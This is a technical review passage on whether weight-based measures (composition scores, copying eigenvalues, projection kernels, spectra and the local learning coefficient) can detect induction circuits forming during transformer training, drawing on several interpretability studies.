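Stacking the heads into one matrix can hide the change completely. In Pythia 1.4B, a learned direction shows up in the spectrum of one head's query weights once its strength exceeds the threshold of 0.5 given above. The whole layer's query weights form a square matrix, for which the threshold is 1, so a direction with strength between 0.5 and 1 is visible in the head's spectrum but not in the layer's.

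If one head contains a direction of strength 0.8, its largest singular value rises to about 1.34, clearly above the bulk edge of 1.25. In the whole layer's matrix, the same direction produces no outlier, because the random weights of the other 15 heads raise the bulk edge to 2. A whole-layer spectrum with no visible event is therefore weak evidence that no individual head changed.

### Tests of spectra against what heads do

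No published study appears to have tracked both the spectra and the induction scores of individual heads through the same training run. *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads* has the most complete spectral data, covering every head at every public checkpoint, but it does not label heads by function. Xu's study includes those labels but examines only W_O.

Borodin and colleagues tested whether the spectra of individual heads reveal which heads matter, though for mathematics instead of induction. In models that had trained further on mathematics, they reset heads, a few at a time, to their weights from before that training. A good ranking would put the unimportant heads first, so that many could be reset before accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell.

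Ranking heads by how well a power law fitted their spectra, by the exponent of that power law, or by how much their weights had changed in size or direction did about as well as ordering them at random. Resetting each head on its own and measuring the loss of accuracy gave a better order, but this requires running the model on data. Borodin and colleagues concluded that spectral measures of single heads are not very useful for judging a head's importance.

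One ranking of heads based only on weights did succeed. It used the difference between how much each head's weights changed after training on mathematics and how much they changed after training on ordinary text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this difference gave a better order than testing the heads one by one, and resetting about 15 per cent of the heads in this order raised accuracy by up to 4 per cent. The weights contained information about which heads mattered, but finding it required a second training run for comparison. The test has limited bearing on induction, because resetting a single head changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, whereas a few heads make up most of an induction circuit.

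## Do weight measures built around the induction circuit detect it?

In an induction circuit, a later head reads information that an earlier head writes, and researchers can look for this connection in the weights. In one small language model, the heads that would form the circuit began to connect well before the induction heads' attention changed. In larger models, the connection is harder to distinguish from chance, and a refinement of the measure fails to detect induction circuits even though it clearly detects others.

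### The composition score

A previous-token head copies information from position j − 1 into the stream at position j, where it adds W_OV x_{j−1}. When a later head computes its attention from position i to position j, its score then includes the term

x_iᵀ W_QK W_OV x_{j−1}

The product W_QK W_OV is large if the later head's keys read from the directions in which the earlier head writes. Elhage and colleagues based their composition score on this product:

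composition score = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. This version measures K-composition, which induction depends on. Transposing W_QK gives the version for queries, and replacing it with the later head's OV matrix gives the version for values.

Yamagiwa and colleagues rewrite the score in terms of singular values and directions:

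score² = Σ p_i q_j (v_i · u_j)²

The later head reads along the directions v_i, and the earlier head writes along the directions u_j. p_i and q_j are the shares of each matrix's summed squared singular values that belong to v_i and u_j, respectively. If the two heads' directions are unrelated, each squared dot product averages 1/d_model. Each matrix's shares add up to one, so the expected score is about 1/√d_model regardless of the spectra, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

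For a small example, take a stream of 100 dimensions, where chance gives 0.1. The earlier head writes along two directions with strengths 3 and 1, and the later head reads along two directions with strengths 3 and 1. Each matrix then has a norm of √10. Suppose the heads have just one direction in common:

- If both heads use it strongly, the score is 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9.
- If one uses it strongly and the other weakly, the score is 0.3.
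- If both use it weakly, the score is 0.1, the same as chance.

The score is therefore higher for connections through a single dominant direction. Two heads that use the same k directions, all equally, score 1/√k, which is 0.25 for 16 directions and 0.125 for 64. Since matching arbitrary tokens takes many directions, even a perfect induction circuit may have a modest score.

The spectra affect how widely chance scores vary, but not their average. The squared score varies by about 2 per cent around its average for two heads with 64 equal singular values each, and by about 35 per cent if each head has a participation ratio (physics formula) of 4. Most heads in Pythia 1.4B develop a dominant singular value early in training, so some pairs could score highly at that stage without having learned to communicate. A fair baseline would keep each head's spectrum and rotate its directions at random.

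### Copying eigenvalues and the QK trace

A composition score does not show whether the later head copies the token it finds. Elhage and colleagues tested for copying with the matrix W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U turns vectors into logits. Each entry gives the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. They summarised the eigenvalues λ_k as

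copying score = Σ λ_k / Σ |λ_k|

which lies between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a head that copies each token has eigenvalues 1 and 1 and scores 1. A head that swaps the tokens has eigenvalues 1 and −1 and scores 0, and a head that suppresses each token scores −1. All three have the same singular values. The calculation is cheap, because the nonzero eigenvalues are those of the much smaller matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small.

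The copying score can still be high for a matrix that doesn't reliably copy. The matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so it gets a perfect score of 1, but attending to the second token raises the first token's logit ten times as much as the second's. A high score also doesn't show that a head is an induction head, since Elhage and colleagues found copying heads in one-layer models, which have no induction heads.

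The matching half of the circuit has a similar test. In the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E, each entry gives how strongly one current token attends to positions where the earlier head has copied in another token. Induction requires a large diagonal, because token A should match a stored A. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, would be near zero if the later head read the earlier head's output but matched the wrong tokens, while the composition score could be just as high.

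The trace that Olsson and colleagues tracked during training depends on both the connection between the heads and how well the earlier head's attention matches that of an ideal previous-token head. A rise in the trace therefore can't show by itself that the connection came before the attention pattern.

### Composition before induction in a two-layer model

The best evidence for an early signal comes from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and a width of 256. They used the local learning coefficient to divide its training into stages, then looked for what changed in each.

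| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position. The heads of the future induction circuit began to compose |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token scores rose in two first-layer heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Previous-token scores kept rising, prefix-matching scores rose in two second-layer heads, and in-context learning improved |

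If prefix matching began to rise at step 8,500, composition preceded it by 2,000 to 7,600 steps. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit form before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. Outputs did change between steps 900 and 6,500, as the model learned common sequences, and previous-token attention also rose slightly in some first-layer heads, so the lead over the induction heads' attention is clearer than the lead over previous-token attention.

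The result is also limited because Hoogland and colleagues used composition scores to decide which first-layer heads belonged to the circuit. Heads chosen for high scores must have gained them at some point, so only the timing of the rise is informative. The plot includes few other heads, so it does not show how many pairs began to compose early but never formed a circuit. The training stages recurred in five runs with different seeds, but the composition curves come from only one run.

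The early rise might also come from the model's position embeddings. By step 6,400, one direction accounted for 94 per cent of their variation. Heads that write and read along such a direction could raise one another's composition scores without matching tokens. A trace like the one above would help distinguish the two explanations, because it measures whether tokens match themselves.

Hoogland and colleagues define their prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which would identify duplicate-token heads rather than induction heads. But in-context learning improves at the same time as the score, which suggests that the heads do perform induction and that the written definition is a mistake.

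### Where ablations and composition scores disagreed

Singh and colleagues checked composition scores against ablations and preferred the ablations. Their two-layer network had a width of 64, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Its input was two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image from the same class as one of them, and its task was to output the third image's label. The labels were random each time, so the network had to get the answer from the context. Choosing between the two labels at random gives 50 per cent accuracy.

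To test a connection, Singh and colleagues left only one head active in each layer. They kept the second layer's value vectors as they were in the intact network, so the first-layer head could affect only where the second-layer head attended. Three first-layer heads supported above-chance accuracy:

- Head 1 worked with second-layer head 3.
- Head 2 worked with second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3. Its connection to head 3 was the strongest, with 90 per cent accuracy.
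- Head 5 worked with second-layer heads 1 and 3.

Singh and colleagues named only two of these six connections as visible in the K-composition scores, those from head 2 to heads 1 and 3. The scores also showed a connection from head 6 to the values of head 3, which agreed with the ablations. Overall, they found the scores much noisier and harder to interpret.

Part of the noise may come from the formula, which uses W_O and W_K in place of the OV and QK matrices. These factors can change without changing what the head does. The network's small size may also contribute. If its heads have eight dimensions each, unrelated heads with flat spectra would score about 0.125, give or take 8 per cent, whereas the variation in GPT-2 small would be 1 per cent.

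Ablations can also be misleading. When Singh and colleagues removed one first-layer head at a time, only head 2 seemed to matter much, because the other two previous-token heads could compensate for each other's absence. They found all three by keeping one head at a time and removing the rest.

These tests used the finished network, so they do not contradict the early rise that Hoogland and colleagues saw. They show that a composition score does not reliably identify which heads form the circuit, which matters if the score is used to flag individual heads.

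### Correlation and clamping

A composition score computed at every checkpoint is a progress measure. Singh and colleagues argue that progress measures provide only correlational evidence, because a quantity can change alongside a mechanism without influencing how it forms. They illustrate this with a model that learns three vectors, a, b and c, whose product must match a target. Each vector learns slowly while the other two are small, so the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly.

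A version with single numbers shows how such a system can produce an apparent early warning. Suppose the behaviour is the product of a, b and c, each with a target of 1. When each has reached 0.5, the product is only 0.125, so a measure of a alone would be halfway to its target when the behaviour was an eighth of the way there. The early composition in Hoogland and colleagues' model could have a similar explanation, in which one part of the circuit was developing but the behaviour required several.

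Singh and colleagues instead use clamping, which fixes some of the network's activations at ideal values from the start of training. In the toy model, a is learned smoothly if b and c are fixed at their targets. It jumps in ordinary training, although nothing about a alone requires a jump. A progress measure for a would show the jump but not its cause.

They then clamped parts of the induction circuit:

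- With a perfect previous-token attention pattern in one first-layer head, the loss still had a plateau and a sudden drop, much as before.
- With the whole first-layer computation supplied, the sudden drop remained but took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.
- With perfect matching supplied, so that the network had only to learn copying, the loss fell smoothly.
- With the first layer and copying both supplied, so that the network had only to learn the second layer's matching, the loss also fell almost smoothly.

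Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden drop comes from three interacting parts: the previous-token computation, matching and copying. Training on more image classes made matching slower to learn, while more labels made copying slower. K-composition measures the connection used for matching, so if copying were the slow part, K-composition might rise at its usual time even though the induction head formed late. Tracking the copying eigenvalues as well could reveal the delay.

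Singh and colleagues clamped activations because fixing weights gave inconsistent results. When they took the first-layer weights from a trained network, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random seed. The directions that carry information between heads evidently depend on the starting weights. A detector therefore can't use the same directions for every model, but it can compare heads within one run.

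Clamping can't replace a weight measure for monitoring saved checkpoints, because it requires the training data and new training runs, and the researcher must already know which computation to clamp. But it could test whether early composition matters. For example, a researcher could prevent two heads from composing until step 6,500 and see whether induction is delayed.

### Composition through single directions

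Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, also found the ordinary composition score too noisy. In GPT-2 small, pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo et al. therefore split each matrix into its singular components, σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, and scored each component separately.

For one component of the earlier head's OV matrix, σ_k cancels and the score becomes ‖W u_k‖ / ‖W‖, where W is the later head's matrix. This measures how strongly the later head reads from one direction the earlier head writes to, regardless of how strongly the earlier head writes there. It can reveal a connection that is hard to see in the full score. For example, if one of 64 equally strong components scores 0.3 and the others score 0.036, the full score is only about 0.052.

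Merullo and colleagues tested the method on a circuit that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". In this circuit, inhibition heads make a later "mover" head less likely to copy the repeated name. One component of an inhibition head composed with the mover head more strongly than the average component, by five standard deviations. Deleting the top component of an inhibition head generally weakened the inhibition by 7 to 14 per cent. A duplicate-token head also passed information to the inhibition heads through two components.

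The method did not work for induction. Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2 small. The likely reason is that the circuits carry different information. One or two directions are enough to mark a name as first or second, or a token as repeated, but an induction head needs the identity of the previous token. The result fits the theoretical argument that matching takes many directions, although it comes from one example pair of heads.

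Merullo and colleagues also took an inhibition component from the fully trained Pythia 160M and measured how well it separated the two names in activations from earlier checkpoints. This method requires text as well as the final weights, so it does not show that anyone could have recognised the component from the weights alone while it was forming.

### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave every direction equal weight. The 64 columns of a head's output matrix W_O span a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, which contains everything the head can write. A later head's key weights span another, which contains everything its keys can read. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular, length-one directions that span the two subspaces, then

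projection kernel = ‖Uᵀ U′‖²

The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces. It ranges from 0 to 64, and when every angle is either 0 or 90 degrees, it equals the number of directions the subspaces share. In the 100-dimensional example above, the heads share one direction in all three cases, so the projection kernel is always 1, although the composition score ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

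In GPT-2 small, two random 64-dimensional subspaces have an average projection kernel of 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. One fully shared extra direction would stand out clearly from this baseline. But some of the distributions that Yamagiwa and colleagues measured had a noticeably different spread from the one the random formula predicts, so they advise caution in using the formula for significance tests. The projection kernel doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head, unlike the version of the composition score that Singh and colleagues used.

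In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large for only two of the head pairs compared, and these paired each of the two previous-token heads with the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs and relatively high for many other pairs. But the projection kernel was small between the second-strongest induction head and both previous-token heads, so the projection kernel may have missed part of the circuit.

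In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel again linked previous-token heads to induction heads. It also gave high values to many pairs involving head 7 of layer 4, which mostly attends to its own position. A large overlap with a later head's keys is therefore not specific to induction.

The two measures of K-composition had a rank correlation of 0.84 across all pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3 per cent by either measure. They agree on the broad ranking but not on which pairs are most strongly connected, and a circuit detector has to identify those pairs.

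Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested how well high-scoring pairs picked out the 36 heads in GPT-2 small with known roles, mostly in the name-completion circuit. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the K-composition versions. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking in GPT-2 small would score about 0.25.

| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score | Composition score from W_O and W_K |
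|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.451 | 0.352 | 0.359 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.283 | 0.157 | 0.261 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.369 | 0.275 | 0.379 |

The projection kernel did better than the standard composition score in all three models, but the simpler version slightly beat it in Qwen2. The test covers several kinds of head, so it does not measure how well either method finds induction circuits.

The projection kernel discards singular values, so it is not a spectral measure and could detect changes that leave the spectrum intact, such as those Borodin and colleagues saw during further training. But it counts a direction that a head hardly uses as much as the head's strongest one, so it would miss a connection that strengthened within subspaces that already overlapped. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results don't show whether the overlap grows before an induction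 head starts to attend correctly.

### Searching for an unknown mechanism

Each of these measures assumes something about the mechanism, and would miss one that works differently.

| Measure | What it assumes | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying eigenvalues | The head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to | A head that turns each token into another, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" |
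| QK trace | The current token should match the same token elsewhere | A head that matches different tokens, such as opening and closing brackets |
| Composition score | Two heads communicate directly, mainly through strong directions | A connection through weak directions or through an MLP layer |
| Composition through single components | One or two directions carry the signal | A signal spread over many directions, as in induction |
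| Projection kernel | Communicating heads have overlapping subspaces | A connection that grows stronger without changing the subspaces, or one through an MLP layer |

Using only the weights, Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for components that compose strongly with the mover head's QK matrix, and found four heads that earlier work had not linked to it. They could not tell from the weights what those heads did, so they ran the model on ordinary text and saw that one of the four often attended to words that could plausibly come next.

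That search started from a head whose function was already known. Without a known head, a search of GPT-2 small would have to check 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers for three kinds of composition. Splitting each earlier head into 64 components gives about 1.8 million scores per checkpoint. Even if only one unrelated component in 100,000 passed the threshold by chance, each checkpoint would produce about 18 false alarms.

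## How do weight spectra compare with the local learning coefficient and the loss curve?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low. In one small language model, changes in the LLC divided training into stages that the loss curve did not clearly show, and the induction circuit formed during two of them. Estimating the LLC takes data, careful calibration and far more computation than computing a weight spectrum. The LLC depends on how the loss responds to changes in the weights, which a spectrum does not capture, so one can change while the other stays the same.

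### What the LLC measures

Take weights w* at a minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. They fill a volume V(ε), which shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller. For very small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases.

With a single weight w, V(ε) is a length:

- If the loss is w², the weights within the tolerance run from −√ε to √ε. The length is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2.
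- If the loss is w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4). The length is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.
- If the loss does not depend on w, the length does not shrink and the LLC is 0.

Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval 100-fold but the second only 10-fold. A lower LLC therefore means a more degenerate minimum, where the weights can change more without raising the loss much. Steepness doesn't affect the LLC, so a loss of 100w² also has an LLC of 1/2. Its interval is ten times shorter than the first at every tolerance but shrinks at the same rate.

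When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLCs of the terms add. A network with d weights that each have a quadratic effect on the loss has an LLC of d/2, which is the maximum. Transformers have a lower LLC partly because some changes to their weights don't affect the loss. For example, the change of basis T described above alters a head's query and key weights but not their product.

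### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can compute the LLC of a real language model exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Hoogland and colleagues used a method introduced by Edmund Lau and colleagues. It perturbs the weights at random, favours perturbations that keep the loss low, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

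The sampler visits weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

where ℓ(w) is the average loss over n data samples, β controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and γ controls how close it stays to w*.

The formula gives the right answer for a single weight. If the loss is w² and γ is negligible, the sampled weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ) above its minimum, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) above the minimum, which gives 1/4.

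In a network, the sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each of its many small steps follows the gradient of the loss on a batch of text, pulls the weights slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, or 4,000 gradient steps in total, with 100 sequences per batch and a step size of 0.001. They give γ as 100 in one place and 200 in another. Covering all the checkpoints took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor, for a model with only 3 million parameters. With fewer chains, further training runs took about 2 hours each on a TPU.

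Poor sampler settings can make an LLC estimate unreliable. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes, and if the steps are too small, it does not converge. If γ is too small, the sampler can escape to weights with a lower loss than w*. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier. The definition of the LLC also requires the weights to be at a minimum, which they rarely are during training. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable curves when γ was large enough, but they have no theory to explain why.

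In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known from theory. Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where many of its estimates also diverged. A version that adapts its step size to each weight was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They then tried both on attention heads in a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown. Only the adaptive version gave consistent curves over training. It failed visibly when its steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return wrong values that looked plausible. The stages described below come from plain SGLD, so repeating the measurement with the adaptive version would be useful.

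Compression provides an independent check in larger models. Storing a weight accurately enough to keep a quadratic loss within ε takes about ½ log₂(1/ε) bits, and a quartic loss requires about half as many. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extended this argument to whole networks. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to a limited set of values, and found the smallest set that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. Over a large range of training checkpoints, the size of this set rose linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98).

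They also compressed the models by factorising their weights, which is closer to measuring rank. Models with higher LLCs again tended to be harder to compress, but the relationship was closest for rounding. These results support the LLC as a measure of a large model's overall complexity, but do not show that it can detect a single circuit forming in one.

### Five stages in a small language model

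Hoogland and colleagues divided training at plateaus in the LLC curve. The idea comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that produced the LLC. Given n data samples, the theory compares regions of weights by their free energy:

free energy ≈ n × loss + LLC × ln n

The region with the lowest free energy receives most of the probability. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. With n samples, the lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.01n, and the higher LLC increases it by 10 ln n. The reduction is larger only above about 9,100 samples. Around that point, Bayesian inference would switch from the simpler solution to the more accurate one, and the LLC would jump. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

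The plateaus gave the four stages described earlier and a final one after step 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues call them LM1 to LM5:

| Stage | Steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | By the end, predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best match to two-token statistics |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Removing the position embeddings began to raise the loss |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form, and the LLC fell |
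| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change |

The LLC fell during stage LM3, while the model was building the first half of its induction circuit. By this measure, the model became simpler as it acquired a new mechanism, so a detector that flagged only increases in complexity would have missed this stage.

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may have caused the fall in the LLC, but did not test this. Theories in which a network learns one direction at a time predict growing complexity, as does the free-energy example above. A falling LLC would also lower the free energy if the loss stayed the same, but no theory yet explains when the LLC should fall during training.

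In three of the five runs with different random seeds, LM5 split into further stages, but the estimates were noisy late in training. The boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for calling a point a plateau. They also show only when something changed, not what changed. Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes in the model after finding the boundaries, and with enough measurements some matches would appear by chance. However, two stages match the two halves of a known circuit, which is better evidence than a match with an arbitrary measurement would be.

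The boundaries were not clearly visible in this language model's loss. But Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the loss when induction heads formed in their models, so the LLC is not always needed to notice their formation.

### What the Hessian missed

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues measure how steeply the loss curves in different directions. Hoogland and colleagues compared Hessian statistics with the LLC in a second model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to predict the outputs of a linear function from examples in its input. The LLC curve had stage boundaries near steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The loss curve clearly showed the first two. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues showed only one of the four.

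Both Hessian statistics depend mainly on the steepest directions, much as stable rank depends mainly on the largest singular value. They also can't distinguish different kinds of flatness. For example, the losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin, but their LLCs there are 1/2 and 1/4. Hoogland and colleagues did not compare Hessian statistics with the LLC in the language model, so these statistics may do better or worse there.

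In the regression model, too, the weights changed around the same time as the LLC. Shortly before step 40,000, the matrices that embed tokens and positions began to lose singular values. Over the next two stages, the LLC fell substantially, and many of the gains in the final layer normalisation went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the loss of these gains explains part of the fall in the LLC, because weights that act only through a zero gain no longer affect the output.

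Both changes can be detected without data, but detecting the second requires reading the gains or folding them into the neighbouring weights before computing a spectrum. The model had already learned to use examples in its input by then, so the changes accompanied a later simplification rather than the start of that ability.

### The LLC of a single head

An LLC for the whole model can't show which head is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates the LLC for one head at a time, letting the sampler change only that head's weights while all the others stay fixed. This weight-refined LLC, like effective rank, gives one number per head at each checkpoint.

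They used the same two-layer language model and sorted its attention heads by what they did at the end of training. Some attended to the previous token, some to the current token, and two were induction heads. The team called the rest multigram heads, because disabling them mostly damaged predictions of common token combinations, including those with gaps between the tokens.

The refined LLC curves of all heads looked similar at first, then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, without information about what the heads did, and the groups matched the head types. In the second layer, induction heads ended with lower values than multigram heads, and multigram heads that had memorised more combinations had higher values. Wang and colleagues interpret the refined LLC as reflecting how much information is needed to describe a head's behaviour, which is less for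 a simple rule such as induction than for a long list of memorised phrases.

This ordering could differ from an ordering by rank. An induction head needs many directions to match and copy arbitrary tokens, so its effective rank may be high even though its rule is simple. No study appears to have compared refined LLCs with the spectra of the same heads. Clustering the spectral curves of Wang and colleagues' model, as *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads* did for Pythia 1.4B, would test this directly because its heads are already labeled.

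The refined LLC can also be computed on different data. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary text with computer code, the values for the second layer's induction heads rose above those for its multigram heads. The two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but on code one was considerably higher. Disabling that head mostly damaged predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it had specialised. A weight spectrum is the same whatever the text, so it can't reveal this difference by itself.

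Changing the data also suggested why the LLC falls in LM3. On text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only simple patterns, the refined LLCs of first-layer multigram heads began to fall in that stage, while those of second-layer heads rose. Wang and colleagues had expected such a change if heads stopped modelling simple patterns to jointly model more complex ones. However, the refined LLCs of separate heads need not add up to the LLC of the model, so this may explain only part of the fall.

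The method has limits for detecting circuits as they form. The clustering used each head's whole curve, which is available only after training. Wang and colleagues also trust the order of the estimates more than their values, because they can't check the values against a known answer.

### Rank and LLC in transformers that sort lists

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) tracked the LLC and a measure of rank through the same training runs. They trained a one-layer attention-only transformer to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model had two heads of size 48 and a residual stream of width 96.

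Their "Circuit Rank" is not the rank of the QK or OV matrix alone. They first multiplied each matrix by the embedding matrix W_E or the unembedding matrix W_U, so that its rows and columns stood for the 52 tokens in the vocabulary:

W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E and W_U W_OV W_E

They then added up the ordinary ranks of these matrices for both heads. Each matrix has rank 48 before training, so the total starts at 192. The total can fall because a head has lost directions or because the embeddings have lost them. Like any ordinary rank, it can also stay the same when the singular values change a lot.

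In the standard run, the two measures agreed in only one of the two periods when the model changed:

- During the first hundred steps, the model rapidly learned to sort. The LLC rose quickly, but the Circuit Rank did not change.
- Both measures then stayed fairly constant, while the two heads copied overlapping sets of numbers.
- Later, the heads divided the numbers between them, each copying its own ranges. The Circuit Rank and the LLC both fell, and so did the loss.

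The Circuit Rank therefore did not detect when the model first learned its task, only a later simplification. Effective rank or stable rank might have changed earlier.

Urdshals and Urdshals set the stage boundaries partly by eye, and they date the division of the numbers between heads to when the Circuit Rank began to fall. The timing of that fall is therefore not independent evidence that it marks the division. The LLC also fell slightly in a model with only one head, which has no other head to share the numbers with, so the fall in the LLC is not specific to the division.

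In a run without layer normalisation, the Circuit Rank fell substantially while the model was sorting with only 20 per cent accuracy. The LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers between them. Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the early fall in rank to weight decay. When they trained without weight decay, the heads still divided the numbers and the LLC still fell. A detector based on Circuit Rank would have triggered too early in the run without layer normalisation, and too late to catch the initial learning in the standard run.

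### The exact relation in linear networks

For two-layer linear networks, mathematicians know exactly how the LLC depends on rank. Such a network computes y = BAx, where A and B are weight matrices, and it learns from noisy examples of a linear function. The rank of that function's matrix is the true rank r. Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the problem in 2005 for all layer sizes and true ranks, according to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024). When both layers are d × d, the general formula that Hitchcock and Hoogland restate reduces to

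LLC = (3d² + 2dr − r²) / 8

plus an extra 1/8 if d − r is odd. This is the lowest LLC of any weights that compute the function exactly.

The last column of the table uses the shape of a head's QK or OV product in GPT-2 small, which goes from 768 dimensions to 64 and back to 768.

| True rank | 1 × 1 layers | 2 × 2 layers | 64 × 64 layers | 768 → 64 → 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1,536 | 24,064 |
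| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,552 | 24,432 |
| 2 | – | 2 | 1,567.5 | 24,799.5 |
| 16 | – | – | 1,760 | 29,920 |
| 64 | – | – | 2,048 | 47,104 |

With 2 × 2 layers, the LLC rises from 1.5 to 2 when the true rank goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 2 when the rank goes to 2. The network has eight weights, but the data determine only the four entries of the product BA. At full rank, four directions in weight space are changes of basis that leave BA the same. The loss is quadratic in the other four, which contribute 1/2 each, so the LLC is 2.

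In wide layers with a narrow bottleneck, such as those of an attention head, the LLC nearly doubles between true rank 0 and full rank. Each extra direction raises the LLC by about 350 to 370. Rank and the LLC are therefore related in larger matrices, although the 2 × 2 case shows that rank can change while the LLC stays the same.

Even so, the formula can't convert a head's spectrum into an LLC. It uses the rank of the function to be learned, whereas a head's spectrum includes random directions left over from the start of training, whether or not they affect the loss. This may be why the list-sorting model's LLC rose at the start while its rank stayed at the maximum.

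The formula also does not depend on the sizes of the nonzero singular values. True matrices with singular values (1, 1) and (1, 0.01) both have rank 2, so both give an LLC of 2, but their effective ranks are 2 and about 1.06.

Two networks can compute the same function but have different LLCs. If the true rank is 0 and the 2 × 2 matrices A and B are both zero, the LLC is 1.5. If A is zero but B is invertible, only the four entries of A affect the loss near that point, and the LLC is 2. The product BA is zero in both cases, so its spectrum is the same. Hitchcock and Hoogland used such differences to test whether samplers work equally well at more and less degenerate points. They found that plain SGLD was accurate at typical points but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones.

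The linear case is most useful for checking estimates. For a network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and true rank 3, *Learning under Singularity* (2024) gives an exact coefficient of 6 and a numerical estimate of 6.33. But *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that computing the coefficient requires knowing the true rank, which is often what the statistician is trying to determine. No comparable formula exists for a full transformer, where attention adds a softmax and interactions between layers.

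### How the methods compare

Another weakness of spectra is that a direction's share of the energy need not match its importance. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) took the change in each of a model's main weight matrices since the start of training and kept only its strongest singular components. Keeping 50 components retained about 88 per cent of the energy but left accuracy at chance. Accuracy began to recover only at 80 to 100 components. The learned solution was simple across all the matrices together, but the individual matrices did not have low rank, so a search for low rank in one matrix at a time would have missed that simplicity.

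The table compares the methods covered so far. The compute requirements are from the cited experiments or follow from the calculation itself, so they are only a rough guide for other models.

| Signal | Data needed | Cost | What it detected | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight spectra | None | One small decomposition per QK or OV matrix | An early fall in stable rank in most heads of Pythia 1.4B; a later simplification in the list-sorting model | Heads with different functions can have the same spectrum; Circuit Rank missed the learning of the sorting task |
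| Composition scores | None | A few matrix products per pair of heads | Connections between future circuit heads during LM2, before the induction heads' attention changed | Scores are noisy and can miss connections through weak directions or MLP layers |
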